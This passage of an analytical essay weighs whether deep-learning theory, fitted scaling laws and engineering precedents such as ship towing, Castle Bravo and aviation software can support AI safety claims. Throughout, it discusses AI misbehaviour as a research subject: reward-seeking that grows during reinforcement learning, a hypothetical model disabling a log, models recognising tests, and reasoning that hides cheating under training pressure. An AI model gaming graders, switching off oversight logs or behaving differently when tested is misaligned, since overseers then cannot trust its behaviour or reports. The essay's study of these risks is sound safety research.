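This result is only partly derived, because the theory describes an infinitely wide network and does not show how wide a real one has to be for the result to hold. The method works at ordinary widths only if the best settings stop changing early enough as width grows. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that a few statistics of the network settle quickly and largely determine the best settings, which would explain why the method works.

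The theory of depth is less settled. Theorists can keep a very deep network stable by dividing each layer's contribution by the number of layers or by the square root of that number. In transformers, the two choices lead to qualitatively different solutions, and it isn't clear which one researchers should study.

μP does not predict a model's loss, but it can make a scaling law more trustworthy. Badly tuned small models helped to produce the wrong exponent in the 2020 law, and a theory that gives every model comparable settings removes some of that error. For the logging developer, this may be the most useful result in the field at present. The developer would still be fitting a curve, but the small runs would resemble the planned one more closely.

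### A scaling law that ends where the patterns run out

In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) derived a scaling law in full for a much simpler system than a language model. They generated artificial data from M hidden patterns whose strengths fall off as a power law from strongest to weakest. The correct answers are random combinations of these patterns. The model sees N features, each a random mixture of the patterns, and uses T examples to learn how to weight the features. *Neural Scaling Laws From Large-N Field Theory* (2024), which studies the same set-up, points out that this model is equivalent to a two-layer linear network whose first layer stays random.

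When N and T are large, the error falls as a power law in either one until the other becomes the bottleneck. It therefore makes sense to increase N and T in proportion to each other, which agrees well with the 2022 rule for language models.

A simplified calculation shows where the power law comes from. Suppose a model with N features captures the N strongest patterns perfectly and misses the rest. Its error is then the sum of the missing patterns' strengths. If the i-th strongest pattern has strength 1/i², the errors are as follows.

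| Features (N) | Error with unlimited patterns | Error with 5,000 patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0952 | 0.0950 |
| 100 | 0.00995 | 0.00975 |
| 1,000 | 0.00100 | 0.00080 |
| 2,500 | 0.00040 | 0.00020 |
| 5,000 | 0.00020 | 0 |

With unlimited patterns, the error follows a power law, almost exactly 1/N. With 5,000 patterns, the number Maloney and colleagues used in one simulation, the error is nearly the same up to 100 features, then drops below the power law and reaches zero at 5,000 features. If the answers also contain random noise, the error levels off at the noise level. The full calculation is harder because random mixtures capture the patterns imperfectly, but performance still plateaus because the data's power law ends.

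A researcher who fitted a curve to models with up to 100 features would see almost no sign that the power law ends, because errors in that range differ from a power law by only 2 per cent. Counting the patterns in the data would let the researcher predict where it ends.

Nobody has found such an end for the text that language models train on. Another important limitation is that the model's features are fixed, whereas a language model learns its features. Simon and colleagues report that fixed-feature theories often overestimate how much data a real network needs.

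### Predicting an exponent from text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts how quickly loss falls as training data grow, for networks that learn their own features from real text. The prediction depends on two statistical properties of the text and applies when the model is large enough that only the data limit it.

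One is how much a longer context helps to predict the next token. The uncertainty that remains after n tokens of context falls towards its lowest possible value as n^(−γ). The other is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance. For tokens n positions apart, it falls as n^(−β).

The argument then has three steps. First, a model can only learn from a correlation that stands out from chance, and in a text of P tokens, chance produces correlations of about 1/√P. Tokens n positions apart are therefore useful as long as n^(−β) is larger than P^(−1/2), which means up to a distance of about

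n* = P^(1/(2β))

Second, if the model makes good use of everything within that distance, its remaining avoidable loss comes from what lies beyond it, which is about (n*)^(−γ). Third, combining the two gives

avoidable loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

The researchers measured γ and β for TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and for WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles.

| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent |
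|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

For TinyStories, this means that ten times as much text lets the model use a context 3.7 times as long and removes 35 per cent of the avoidable loss.

They then trained transformers on different amounts of each text, and the losses fell at close to the predicted rates. For WikiText, the measured exponent agreed with the prediction within the uncertainties, however many of the eight data points they included. For TinyStories, it agreed for up to 10 of the first 12 points.

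A more demanding test used the loss at each context length separately. These curves look quite different, but the theory predicts that they should all coincide when rescaled in a particular way, and they very nearly did. This result is less likely to occur by chance than a single matching slope.

Cagnetta and colleagues describe the theory as having "no free parameters", which is true in the sense that they didn't adjust γ or β to match the scaling law. But there are far too many possible contexts to measure γ by counting words, so they estimated it from the losses of trained models, using the largest amount of text available. Other architectures gave consistent values, which is good evidence that γ is a property of the text and not of the model. A developer who wanted a forecast would still have to train a model first.

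The second step of the argument is also an assumption. The researchers checked it for contexts of up to 12 tokens and found that models learned to use short contexts faster than the overall loss fell. They expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks, which learn long contexts much less efficiently.

A larger gap separates these experiments from current practice. The useful context in the experiments was a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences at most, while the largest models train on trillions of tokens and can process over 100,000 at once. In WikiText, the correlations start to follow a different power law beyond about 32 tokens, so the theory implies that the exponent should change once a model has enough training data to use longer contexts.

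The theory gives the slope of the curve, but not the irreducible loss, the constant in front of the power law, or the exponent for model size. Knowing the slope would still help in choosing between laws A and B, which fitted the same small runs with exponents of 0.15 and 0.17. A theory that could predict the exponent for compute to within 0.013, as this one does for TinyStories data, might just tell them apart, but the uncertainty for WikiText is too large to do so.

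Researchers disagree even about what causes scaling laws. *Neural Scaling Laws From Large-N Field Theory* treats a power law in the data as a necessary condition. But Cagnetta and colleagues cite experiments in which networks trained on random walks through a graph followed scaling laws even though the data had no explicit power law. They also cite an account that attributes scaling laws to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. If either kind of mechanism matters for language models, their scaling may continue past the point where the data's power law ends.

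Simon and colleagues still list predicting exponents as an open problem, though they describe the work on natural language as progress and expect theorists to solve the problem within the next decade.

### Regularities that nobody has derived

Some of the most useful regularities have even less theory behind them. Networks often develop similar internal representations even when they have different architectures or are trained on different kinds of data. In one case, two image generators with quite different designs produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

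If different models generally learn similar representations, a safety researcher could study one model and expect the findings to apply to others. Researchers can partially explain this convergence in simplified networks. But they don't agree on how to measure the similarity of two representations, and Simon and colleagues cite recent work in which the apparent convergence depended heavily on the measure. Until researchers settle this, anyone who finds the mechanism that leads a small model to disable a log has to look for it again in the large one.

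### When a more complex solution takes over

The theories so far mostly predict how fast the loss falls. Singular learning theory, which Hoogland recommends as a foundation for AI safety, is about what kind of solution a model learns. The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed its mathematics, which describes Bayesian learning, where the learner keeps a probability distribution over all possible parameter settings and updates it as data arrive.

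Two things determine the total weight of a group of similar solutions. The first is how well they fit. After n examples, a solution with an average loss of L has a weight proportional to e^(−nL). The second is how many settings of the parameters give nearly the same result. With n examples, a learner can distinguish losses that differ by about 1/n, and the share of settings within that distance of the best one shrinks as n^(−λ). Multiplying the two weights and taking minus the logarithm gives the free energy:

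F = nL + λ log n

The group with the lowest free energy has the most weight. The learning coefficient, λ, measures complexity. In an ordinary statistical model, λ is half the number of parameters. Neural networks usually have a smaller λ, because many combined changes to their parameters leave the output the same.

Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.001 lower than a simple one, but its λ is higher by 10. Its advantage from the better fit is 0.001n, and its penalty for the extra complexity is 10 log n, where log is the natural logarithm. The two are equal when n is about 117,000.

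| Examples (n) | Benefit of the better fit | Cost of the complexity | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100.0 | 115.1 | 3.7 million to 1 for the simple solution |
| 117,000 | 117.0 | 116.7 | About even |
| 130,000 | 130.0 | 117.8 | 210,000 to 1 for the complex solution |

The change is sharp. A learner with 100,000 examples would make virtually no use of the complex solution, while one with 130,000 would use it almost exclusively. Both terms of the formula are smooth, so a sudden change in behaviour does not require a discontinuous mechanism.

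To calculate the crossing, though, a researcher has to know that the complex solution exists, so the calculation can't cover a dangerous solution that nobody has thought of. The researcher also has to know the solution's loss and complexity accurately. If the gap in loss were 0.0005 instead of 0.001, the crossing would move from 117,000 examples to about 248,000. The formula also leaves out smaller terms, which can shift the crossing somewhat.

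The theory could also help predict which solution a model will learn when several fit the training data equally well. Suppose one solution leaves the log running because of the instruction, and another only because the logs on the training servers have a certain name. If the second has a λ lower by 1, a Bayesian learner with 100,000 examples would favour it by 100,000 to 1, and more data of the same kind would increase those odds. A model that learned the second solution might switch off the log on a real server where the log has a different name.

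All of this describes Bayesian learning, not gradient descent. A Bayesian learner compares all the solutions at once, whereas gradient descent follows a single path from one starting point. Gradient descent may never reach the solution with the lowest free energy, or may reach it much later than the formula predicts. The path also depends on the learning rate and batch size, which are not in the formula. The figure of 117,000 examples therefore does not predict when a real training run would change. Simon and colleagues see this research as sharing their goal but using different tools, and hope the two groups will borrow from each other.

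### Why reward-seeking might spread

Reinforcement learning is where theory has come closest to a quantity in a safety claim. Højmark and colleagues found that reward-seeking increased over a training run of OpenAI's o3, and they think reinforcement learning is the main cause. They argue that paying attention to the grader reliably earns reward, whatever the grader's criteria are. If so, training should keep reinforcing this behavior across many different tasks.

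A simple calculation shows why variety in the training tasks might matter. Suppose that, before training, a model works out what the grader wants in 1 of every 10,000 tasks of any kind. It also has a specialised trick for each kind of task, which it uses in 1 of every 100 tasks of that kind. Both approaches always succeed, and the developer trains the model on a million tasks divided equally among different kinds.

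| Kinds of task | Rewards for reward-seeking | Rewards for each specialised trick |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 |

With 10 kinds of task, each trick gets ten times as much reinforcement as reward-seeking. With the same amount of training spread over 1,000 kinds, reward-seeking gets ten times as much as each trick. If reward-seeking started out ten times rarer, the developer would need ten times as many kinds of task to reach the balance point. The balance points form a straight line on a logarithmic plot. *Physics of RL*, an online essay with a more developed toy model, also found a roughly straight boundary.

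The count assumes that the model already shows some reward-seeking, because training can't reinforce something that never happens. It also assumes that reward-seeking earns as much reward as the specialised tricks, and that what the model learns about it in one kind of task carries over fully to the others. If it carried over only weakly, variety would give reward-seeking little advantage. The count covers only the beginning of training, before the frequencies change.

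Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework from Apollo Research for measuring training pressures, applies to such questions more generally. Teun van der Weij and colleagues published it in December 2026 with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and tested it on several models and reinforcement learning methods. It predicts that more varied training at a fixed amount of compute favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

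Most of the debate about reward-seeking has consisted of informal arguments, and a shared measure lets researchers check them. It also suggests an experiment in which a developer holds compute constant, changes the number of kinds of task, and sees whether reward-seeking spreads as predicted. To forecast how common reward-seeking will be at the end of a large run, the developer would also need to know how the pressures change during the run.

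A recent result shows why such experiments are needed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the o3 finding with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. One small replication on a different model doesn't overturn the original finding, and the two models' training may have differed in ways that matter. But a trend that appears in one training run and not in another can't support a forecast until someone explains the difference. The variety of tasks is one possible explanation.

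### Averages and safety quantities

Most of these predictions concern averages or the training process itself.

| Prediction | How much theorists have derived | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| When a deep linear network learns each pattern | All of it, for special starting conditions | Average error |
| Training is unstable above 2/η | All of it, for a quadratic loss | The training process |
| Sharpness settles near 2/η | Why it stays there, but not why it rises in realistic networks | The training process |
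| The best learning rate for a wider network | The infinite limit, but not how soon it applies | The training process |
| Where scaling ends | All of it, for a model with fixed random features | Average error |
| How fast loss falls with more text | The formula, if models learn short contexts quickly | Average loss |
| How fast loss falls with model size or compute | Nothing reliable in realistic settings | Average loss |
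| Different networks learn similar representations | Partial explanations for simplified networks | The finished model's internal parts |
| Which of two known solutions has more weight | The main terms, for Bayesian learning with many examples | Possibly a harmful solution |
| Varied training favours reward-seeking | The direction, under simplifying assumptions | How common a harmful tendency is |

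Only the last two directly concern a quantity that might appear in a safety claim, and neither yet gives a rate for a model a developer plans to train.

Better predictions of the average loss would not fill this gap. Suppose each task in the logging example is 1,000 tokens long, and a single token decides whether the model switches off the log. If the rate rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 640, the average loss over those tasks would rise by only about 0.0000015. A theory would have to predict the loss to about one part in a million to reveal the increase, and even then it could not distinguish a disabled log from any other small error.

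## Would a theory keep working where a fitted law breaks?

Deep learning theory cannot yet predict how often a model will do harm, but many safety researchers value it because they expect it to hold for future models that differ from today's. *Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn*, an online essay, applies this reasoning to the "sharp left turn", a feared moment when AI systems become much more capable and the methods that kept them well behaved suddenly stop working. It argues that methods found by trial and error may depend on details of current models, while a general principle about how neural networks learn would still apply as long as the new system is a neural network.

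According to the essay, the more researchers assume about future systems, the more they can prove or measure, but the more likely an assumption is to be false. It is risky to assume that future systems will resemble the language models of 2023, while assuming only that they will be agents of some kind gives researchers very little to work with. The essay recommends assuming that they will be neural networks. One reader objected that a well-behaved network might build a successor that works on quite different principles.

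The essay gives an example of what such a theory might offer. If networks learn small, separate skills and pick up the most useful ones first, a sudden late leap in general ability would be unlikely, because a network would already have learned any compact skill that useful. The essay describes this only as a plausible hypothesis. If true, it would apply to models nobody has trained yet, which a safety argument needs to cover.

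### Does regulation need a causal theory?

Stanovsky and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from how regulators test cars and drugs. A regulator can test only a few cases and has to draw conclusions about the rest. They argue that a causal theory justifies this step because it identifies which features matter and therefore which cases to test. For example, drug trials include patients of different weights because pharmacologists have reason to think that weight affects the right dose. Deep learning has no such theory, so a regulator can't know which requests would make a representative test.

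They don't demand a perfect theory, only the best one available at the time. But their argument still assumes that only a causal theory can justify extending results from tested cases to untested ones, which is doubtful. Nuclear regulators license reactors using formulas for boiling that nobody can derive from first principles. If a causal theory has to explain the mechanism, the argument would rule out those reactors too. If a well-supported list of the relevant variables is enough, the reactors would meet the standard, but so could an AI system whose developers found such a list by experiment.

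A handful of measurable quantities, such as pressure and flow, describe the conditions in a reactor, so engineers can mark out the tested range and stay inside it. Nobody has a similar list for chatbot requests, so a developer can't easily tell whether a new request resembles the tested ones. That difficulty seems a better reason to distrust AI benchmarks than the lack of a derivation from first principles.

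Theory alone is not enough even for the crash test. Newton's second law implies that a slower crash is gentler, but it does not predict whether the airbag's sensor will respond at the lower speed, so engineers have to test that separately.

An obvious alternative is a benchmark built from real users' requests. Stanovsky and colleagues object that developers will keep changing their models until one passes. Suppose a model passes if it gives no harmful answers to a benchmark's 300 dangerous requests. A model that answers 1 per cent of all such requests harmfully has about a 5 per cent chance of passing. If the developer tries 50 versions that are no safer, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 92 per cent. This is a serious problem, but a regulator can avoid it without a theory of deep learning by drawing new requests for every attempt.

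Stanovsky and colleagues would require a human to approve an AI system's decisions in dangerous uses, however well the system does on benchmarks. But nobody has a complete causal theory of human overseers either. Stanovsky and colleagues point out that the law can hold people responsible and deter them, whereas punishment cannot reform an AI system. That is a fair distinction, but regulators would still need to know whether the overseers catch mistakes or just approve everything, and the practical way to find out is to test them.

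### Data that fit more than one solution

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that theory is necessary for alignment, which it defines as making an AI system try to do what a human wants. Developers mostly pursue alignment by choosing what a model learns from, such as example answers or human preferences. But two networks can do equally well on the training data while working out their answers differently, and may then behave differently in new situations. Ordinary tests may not show which kind of network the developer has. The paper concludes that developers need to understand how data shape a network's internal structure, and how that structure determines its behavior in new situations.

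They also argue that perfect training data might not be enough. In singular learning theory, a Bayesian learner with limited data can end up with a simple solution rather than a more accurate but complex one. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a model might learn a rule of thumb that is right nearly all the time instead of the behaviour its developers wanted. Compressing a model to run on a phone could make this worse, because compression makes the model simpler but somewhat less accurate.

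Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite experiments as evidence that real training can behave like this. Small transformers learning to solve regression problems first approached a simpler solution and then moved to a more complex one, as the theory suggests. In this case, though, the simpler solution generalised to new problems, while the complex one had memorised the training problems. A preference for simplicity can therefore help or hurt, and a developer would need to know which solution is simpler in each case.

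The argument is convincing except for its last step. Ordinary tests may well fail to distinguish two solutions, but it doesn't follow that only a deep theory can. If the logging developer suspects that a model leaves the log running only because of its name, the developer can rename the log and check whether the model still leaves it running.

Choosing experiments is harder when nobody knows which features to suspect. Suppose all the training servers share 20 features that real servers might lack. The developer can change each feature separately in 20 experiments and each pair in another 190, but testing every combination would take over a million. The developer also won't test a feature that isn't on the list. A theory of how data shape a network could help a lot if it showed which features the model was likely to rely on.

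Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also argue from history that engineers needed thermodynamics to make steam engines safe, and that nuclear power plants could not run safely without deep theory. The record of boiler explosions only partly supports the first claim. Nuclear reactors are a precedent for both approaches, because engineers use nuclear physics to calculate how much heat the fuel produces but a fitted law to decide how much heat the water can safely remove.

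They concede that the understanding needed for safety may be out of reach. They also warn that reinforcement learning makes the task harder, because the model's actions affect the data it learns from.

### An exact theory of the wrong kind of network

A theory, like a fitted law, holds only under certain conditions. One of the best-developed theories of deep learning describes infinitely wide networks in a regime where they do not learn features.

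A network with one hidden layer of 10,000 neurons can compute its output by adding up the neurons' contributions and dividing by 100, the square root of 10,000. The contributions are random at first and largely cancel, so dividing by 100 keeps the output at a reasonable size. To raise the output by 1, training only has to raise each contribution by 0.01, because 10,000 × 0.01 / 100 = 1. With 100 million neurons and a divisor of 10,000, the same increase requires each contribution to rise by only 0.0001.

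As a neural network gets wider, training changes each neuron less, even though the output changes as much as in a narrower network. In the limit of infinite width, called the lazy regime, training becomes a linear problem that theorists can solve exactly. The solution connects a network's architecture to the kinds of pattern it learns easily, and can accurately predict how well such a network will do on new data. But the network's features stay fixed during training, unlike those of most real networks.

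The mathematics is correct, but the result depends on the divisor. If the sum is divided by 10,000 instead of 100, each contribution has to change by 1 to raise the output by 1. The same holds at any width if the divisor equals the number of neurons, so the network learns features even in the infinite-width limit.

Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment that shows both regimes in a network of 200 neurons trained to imitate a network of three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its neurons' weights grew and lined up with those of the smaller network. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights hardly moved. The loss fell in both cases, so a good loss curve did not show which theory applied, but measuring how far the weights had moved did.

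The lazy theory may still be useful for some kinds of training. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model comes close to the lazy regime. Like a fitted law, the theory applies only within limits, which researchers have to find by experiment.

### Why does μP work?

Conversely, a method can work well beyond the conditions assumed in its derivation. One example is μP, a set of rules for carrying a learning rate from a narrow network to a wide one.

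*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) lists several assumptions in the derivation that fail in practice. The derivation assumes that the amount of data and the number of training steps stay fixed as width goes to infinity, but developers usually train larger models on more data. It also assumes that weight updates line up fully with the signals passing through the weights, which does not happen even late in training.

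*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) measured this alignment while training language models. According to the derivation, the effect of a given percentage change in the weights on a layer's output grows with the square root of width, so a network 16 times wider should make percentage changes a quarter as large. The effect grew this way only briefly at the start of training. After that, it was about the same at every width, so the percentage changes should have been the same size too.

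Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Over time, this shrinkage balances the growth caused by learning, so the overall size of the weights stays the same. The percentage change in the weights per step is then proportional to √(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. For a network 16 times wider, μP divides η by 16, and the effect on the percentage change depends on how the developer sets λ.

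| Type of weight decay | Learning rate | Decay strength | Percentage change per step, late in training | Does the best learning rate transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | η/16 | λ | One quarter | Poorly |
| Independent | η/16 | 16λ | Unchanged | Well |

A developer who trusted the derivation would have wrongly chosen standard weight decay, which keeps the changes at the prescribed quarter throughout training. Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP mainly makes the start of training gentler, and they could get most of its benefit with a stronger warm-up instead.

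Kalra and Barkeshli instead trace nearly all of the improvement to the learning rate of the embedding layer. μP differs from the usual settings in four ways, and they tested all 16 combinations. The usual settings lower the learning rate of every layer as the network gets wider. Hidden layers need this because each neuron adds up more inputs, but the embedding layer only looks up a list of numbers for each token. Correcting this one setting made the usual scheme work about as well as μP, and reversing the correction within μP made training unstable again.

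Both explanations could be right. Kalra and Barkeshli used independent weight decay scaling under both schemes, so their comparison would not reveal the problem that Kosson and colleagues found with the standard kind.

Theorists are meanwhile trying to extend the derivation. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) shows that the best learning rate has to settle quickly compared with the loss. Suppose a network becomes 100 times wider and the error in the transferred learning rate shrinks tenfold. Near the best setting, the extra loss from that error grows with its square, so it shrinks 100-fold. If the improvement still available from extra width shrinks only tenfold, the extra loss from using the transferred setting soon becomes negligible by comparison.

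So far, the proofs cover networks much simpler than language models. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) covers deep linear networks trained on all their data at every step. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) also covers linear networks, but in the more realistic case where training gets longer as the network gets wider.

The derivation was valuable because it led researchers to a rule that works, but the rule's success was weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism than it seemed. Developers who use μP on large models rely mostly on experiments, as they would with a fitted law.

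### Castle Bravo

A theory can also fail because it leaves something out. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* (2020) gives the designers' predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons, while Brookings' *Castle Bravo* (2014) gives it as 5 to 6. The actual yield was 15 megatons, about two and a half times the prediction.

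About 40 per cent of the lithium in the bomb's fuel was lithium-6. The designers knew that neutrons would turn it into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. They assumed the rest, lithium-7, would contribute almost nothing. But very fast neutrons also split lithium-7, which produced more tritium and much more fusion. The designers understood the reactions they included but left out one that mattered a great deal inside the bomb.

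A curve fitted to earlier results would probably have missed the effect of lithium-7 too, because the first American hydrogen bomb, tested in 1952, used liquid hydrogen fuel instead of a lithium compound. The designers needed a better measurement of how lithium-7 reacts with fast neutrons.

Shortly before the test, the designers also calculated a maximum yield of about 15 megatons, "which is not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations", according to Kunkle and Ristvet's official American history, *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (2013). Their account differs from the common story that a bad forecast caused a disaster. The planners used the maximum yield to protect people and the most likely yield to protect equipment. William Ogle, who led the scientific task group, assumed a maximum above 15 megatons when he set the safe distance for aircraft in December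 1953, before the designers had given an official figure. Kunkle and Ristvet think his caution may have prevented immediate deaths.

The fallout still exposed about 665 islanders to too much radiation. Brookings blames the miscalculated yield, but Kunkle and Ristvet argue that fallout would have reached the inhabited islands even if the prediction had been right. A later 7-megaton test produced a cloud of roughly similar size. Castle Bravo also took place on a reef, so its cloud contained more of the heavy coral debris that falls quickly.

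If they are right, the planners' margin protected the test crews from a mistake in the theory, but even a perfect yield prediction would not have protected the islanders. Protecting them also required predicting where the fallout would land, which depended on the wind and the choice of site.

### What has carried over since 2022

In 2022, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argued that future AI systems will be qualitatively different from current ones, but that empirical findings still generalise surprisingly far. If he is right about both, some experimental results will hold for those future systems even though nobody has a theory to explain them.

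Events since then support both claims to some extent. Models have changed in ways that matter for safety. Many now write out their reasoning before they answer, and some can recognise when they are being tested.

Some older findings have nevertheless lasted. Researchers still use the 2022 formula for loss, and Gao and colleagues' 2022 formula for overoptimisation also fits training methods without a separate reward model. In both cases, though, researchers had to refit the constants for new kinds of model or training.

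Other relations have broken down. In the small training run that Google described in October 2026, suspicious language in a model's reasoning became a poor indicator of cheating once training put pressure on that language. Researchers saw reward-seeking grow in OpenAI's o3, but it did not grow in a small replication on another model.

These few cases suggest that a law's shape lasts longer than its constants, and that a relation is especially likely to break when training acts directly on the measured quantity. The cases are not a random sample, because people tend to remember the findings that lasted. A developer could reasonably use an old formula as a starting point for a new kind of model, but would need new measurements before relying on its numbers.

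### Can theory reach the right level in time?

Safety depends on whether a model deceives people or pursues harmful goals. Even a correct theory of training may explain little about either, because it describes weights and learning rates. Simon and colleagues reply that researchers need to study deep learning at several levels, much as physics, biology and psychology all contribute to understanding people. They place goals and personality at the level of psychology, and expect interpretability to connect that level with their theory.

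This division of labour is sensible, but it means accepting that a theory of training cannot account for deception by itself. Part of the connection is also missing, because researchers have no agreed mathematical definition of the features a network learns. Until they have one, it will be hard to derive which goals a model acquires.

A related worry is that the theory mainly predicts averages. Averages are often enough in physics. The pressure on the walls of a gas container, for example, hardly varies because the gas has so many molecules. But a single unusual phrase might trigger one of a language model's rare failures, and there may be nothing to average out its effect.

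Theorists have worked on neural networks for decades without producing a general theory, so sceptics doubt that one exists. Simon and colleagues answer that large models became available for experiments only recently, that many more researchers now work on the problem, and that most major sciences took decades to develop. These are good reasons to keep trying, but a developer cannot use them to predict when a usable theory will arrive. Simon and colleagues expect theorists to solve ten major open problems within the next decade, which is too late for a developer who must decide on a training run this year.

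They accept that a first-principles account of large language models will take a long time. In the meantime, they hope for "local theories" that explain one part of the process, such as how to set a learning rate. The μP rule supports this hope because it became useful long before anyone could fully explain it.

Some people think researchers need a theory of data instead. Simon and colleagues believe researchers need both, because a model's behaviour depends on the patterns in its data and how it learns them. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues would presumably agree, since they want to trace how patterns in the data become structures in the model.

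The last objection is that AI systems will understand themselves before people understand them. Simon and colleagues think it more likely that human experts will make the important advances with AI's help. That forecast could easily be wrong, but their better reply does not depend on it. If people want to oversee AI systems, they need a theory they can follow themselves. Otherwise they would have to trust an AI system's explanation of why it is safe.

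## How much theory does a given safety claim need?

A developer who can't wait for a complete theory of training can still use parts of one. Engineers often use a little theory to design a small experiment whose results carry over to full scale, then get the numbers they need from the experiment. Kaizer's *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited* treats physics-based models as a special case of data-driven ones, in which engineers know more than they could learn from their current data. How much they need to know beyond the data depends on the claim.

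### Towing a model ship

In the 1870s the British engineer William Froude developed a way to use a small model to predict the drag on a ship. Nobody could calculate the waves a hull makes, and a model towed at the ship's speed makes the wrong pattern of waves. Froude's method relies on the simple fact that the length of a wave in deep water is proportional to the square of its speed.

A 100-metre ship moving at 10 metres per second makes waves about 64 metres long, or 0.64 times its length. A 4-metre model, 25 times shorter, also makes waves 0.64 times its length if engineers tow it at 2 metres per second, one fifth of the ship's speed. The two wave patterns then have the same shape, and the drag from the waves is proportional to the hull's volume, so the ship's wave drag is 25³, or 15,625, times the model's.

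Friction between the water and the hull scales differently from wave resistance. To match it, engineers would have to tow the model 25 times faster than the ship, at 250 metres per second. They can't match both in the same water, so Froude estimated friction separately by towing flat planks of different lengths.

Suppose the ship has 1,500 square metres of hull under water, and engineers measure 25 newtons of drag on the model. A standard friction formula, fitted to experiments, gives the following.

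| Source of drag | Model (newtons) | Ship (newtons) |
|---|---|---|
| Friction, from the formula | 15 | 115,000 |
| Everything else, mainly waves | 10 | 156,000 |
| Total | 25 | 271,000 |

If the engineers multiplied the whole 25 newtons by 15,625, their prediction would be 44 per cent too high. They need theory to choose the towing speed and to decide which part of the drag to multiply, but they don't have to solve for the waves. Froude also checked the method at full scale by measuring the drag on a warship, HMS Greyhound, while another ship towed it.

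The method depends on knowing every factor that affects the result. With a very small model, for example, surface tension changes the waves, so engineers have to use a model large enough to make that effect negligible.

### What should a developer hold fixed?

The closest counterpart in AI is probably μP, a set of rules for adjusting a network's learning rate to its width. Simon and colleagues compare it to nondimensionalisation, in which physicists combine quantities into unitless ratios, such as wavelength to ship length. Some other candidates have less theory behind them.

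| What to hold fixed between small and large runs | Reason for doing so |
|---|---|
| How much a training step changes each neuron's total | A derivation for very wide networks, which experiments have partly corrected |
| Training tokens per parameter | A fitted law, whose best ratio changes with the data and type of model |
| The number of kinds of task in reinforcement learning | A simple argument about which strategies earn the most reward |
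| The model's ability to recognise a test | A plausible worry, but no known way to match it across sizes |

These ratios are most useful for predicting loss. For a given hull shape, drag depends mainly on speed, length, gravity, and the density and viscosity of the water. Nobody has a similar list of variables for how often a model switches off a log. That rate might depend on hundreds of features of the training data, and researchers don't know which ones they could safely ignore.

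The developer may still be able to estimate an unmatched effect separately, as Froude did with friction. Suppose the small models can't recognise a test, but the planned model probably will. The developer could tell the small models that they are being tested and see how their behaviour changes. If the rate of disabled logs fell from 1 in 80,000 to 1 in 400,000, tests of the planned model might make it look five times safer than it is. This assumes that a model reacts the same way whether it is told about a test or recognises one itself, which the developer would have to check.

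### Very rare failures

A claim also needs more evidence when the failure would be worse. If a model fails with probability p on each task, the chance that it completes n independent tasks without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. After n tasks without a failure, the developer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

| Claimed limit | Tasks needed without a failure | Time for 1,000 copies doing one task a minute |
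|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 | 15 minutes |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 50 hours |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 5.7 years |

A limit of 1 in a billion is not absurdly strict. At ten million tasks a day, it allows a failure every 100 days.

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers flight software that may fail at most once in a billion 10-hour missions. Such software would have to run for an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

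Butler and Finelli also asked whether a fitted law could shorten the wait. Programmers usually test software until it fails, fix the bug and resume testing, and the failure rate often falls fairly regularly. In one program, it fell from 98 per cent of inputs after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended this trend and found that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. But the later bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years, and even a perfectly accurate curve would not help the programmers find the bugs sooner.

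Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from a different calculation. If testers start with no opinion about a program and it runs for 1,000 hours without failing, it has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. To expect a billion hours of safe operation, they need either a billion hours of testing or very good reasons for confidence before they start.

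A theory could provide such reasons, and so could a good record with similar programs or a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining these kinds of evidence helps, but not nearly enough to support the most extreme claims. A proof may contain a mistake, for example, and the specification may leave out something about the real world. They also noted that engineers can overload a mechanical part to show that it has strength to spare, but software usually has no equivalent of load. It fails on particular combinations of inputs, which need not look more extreme than others.

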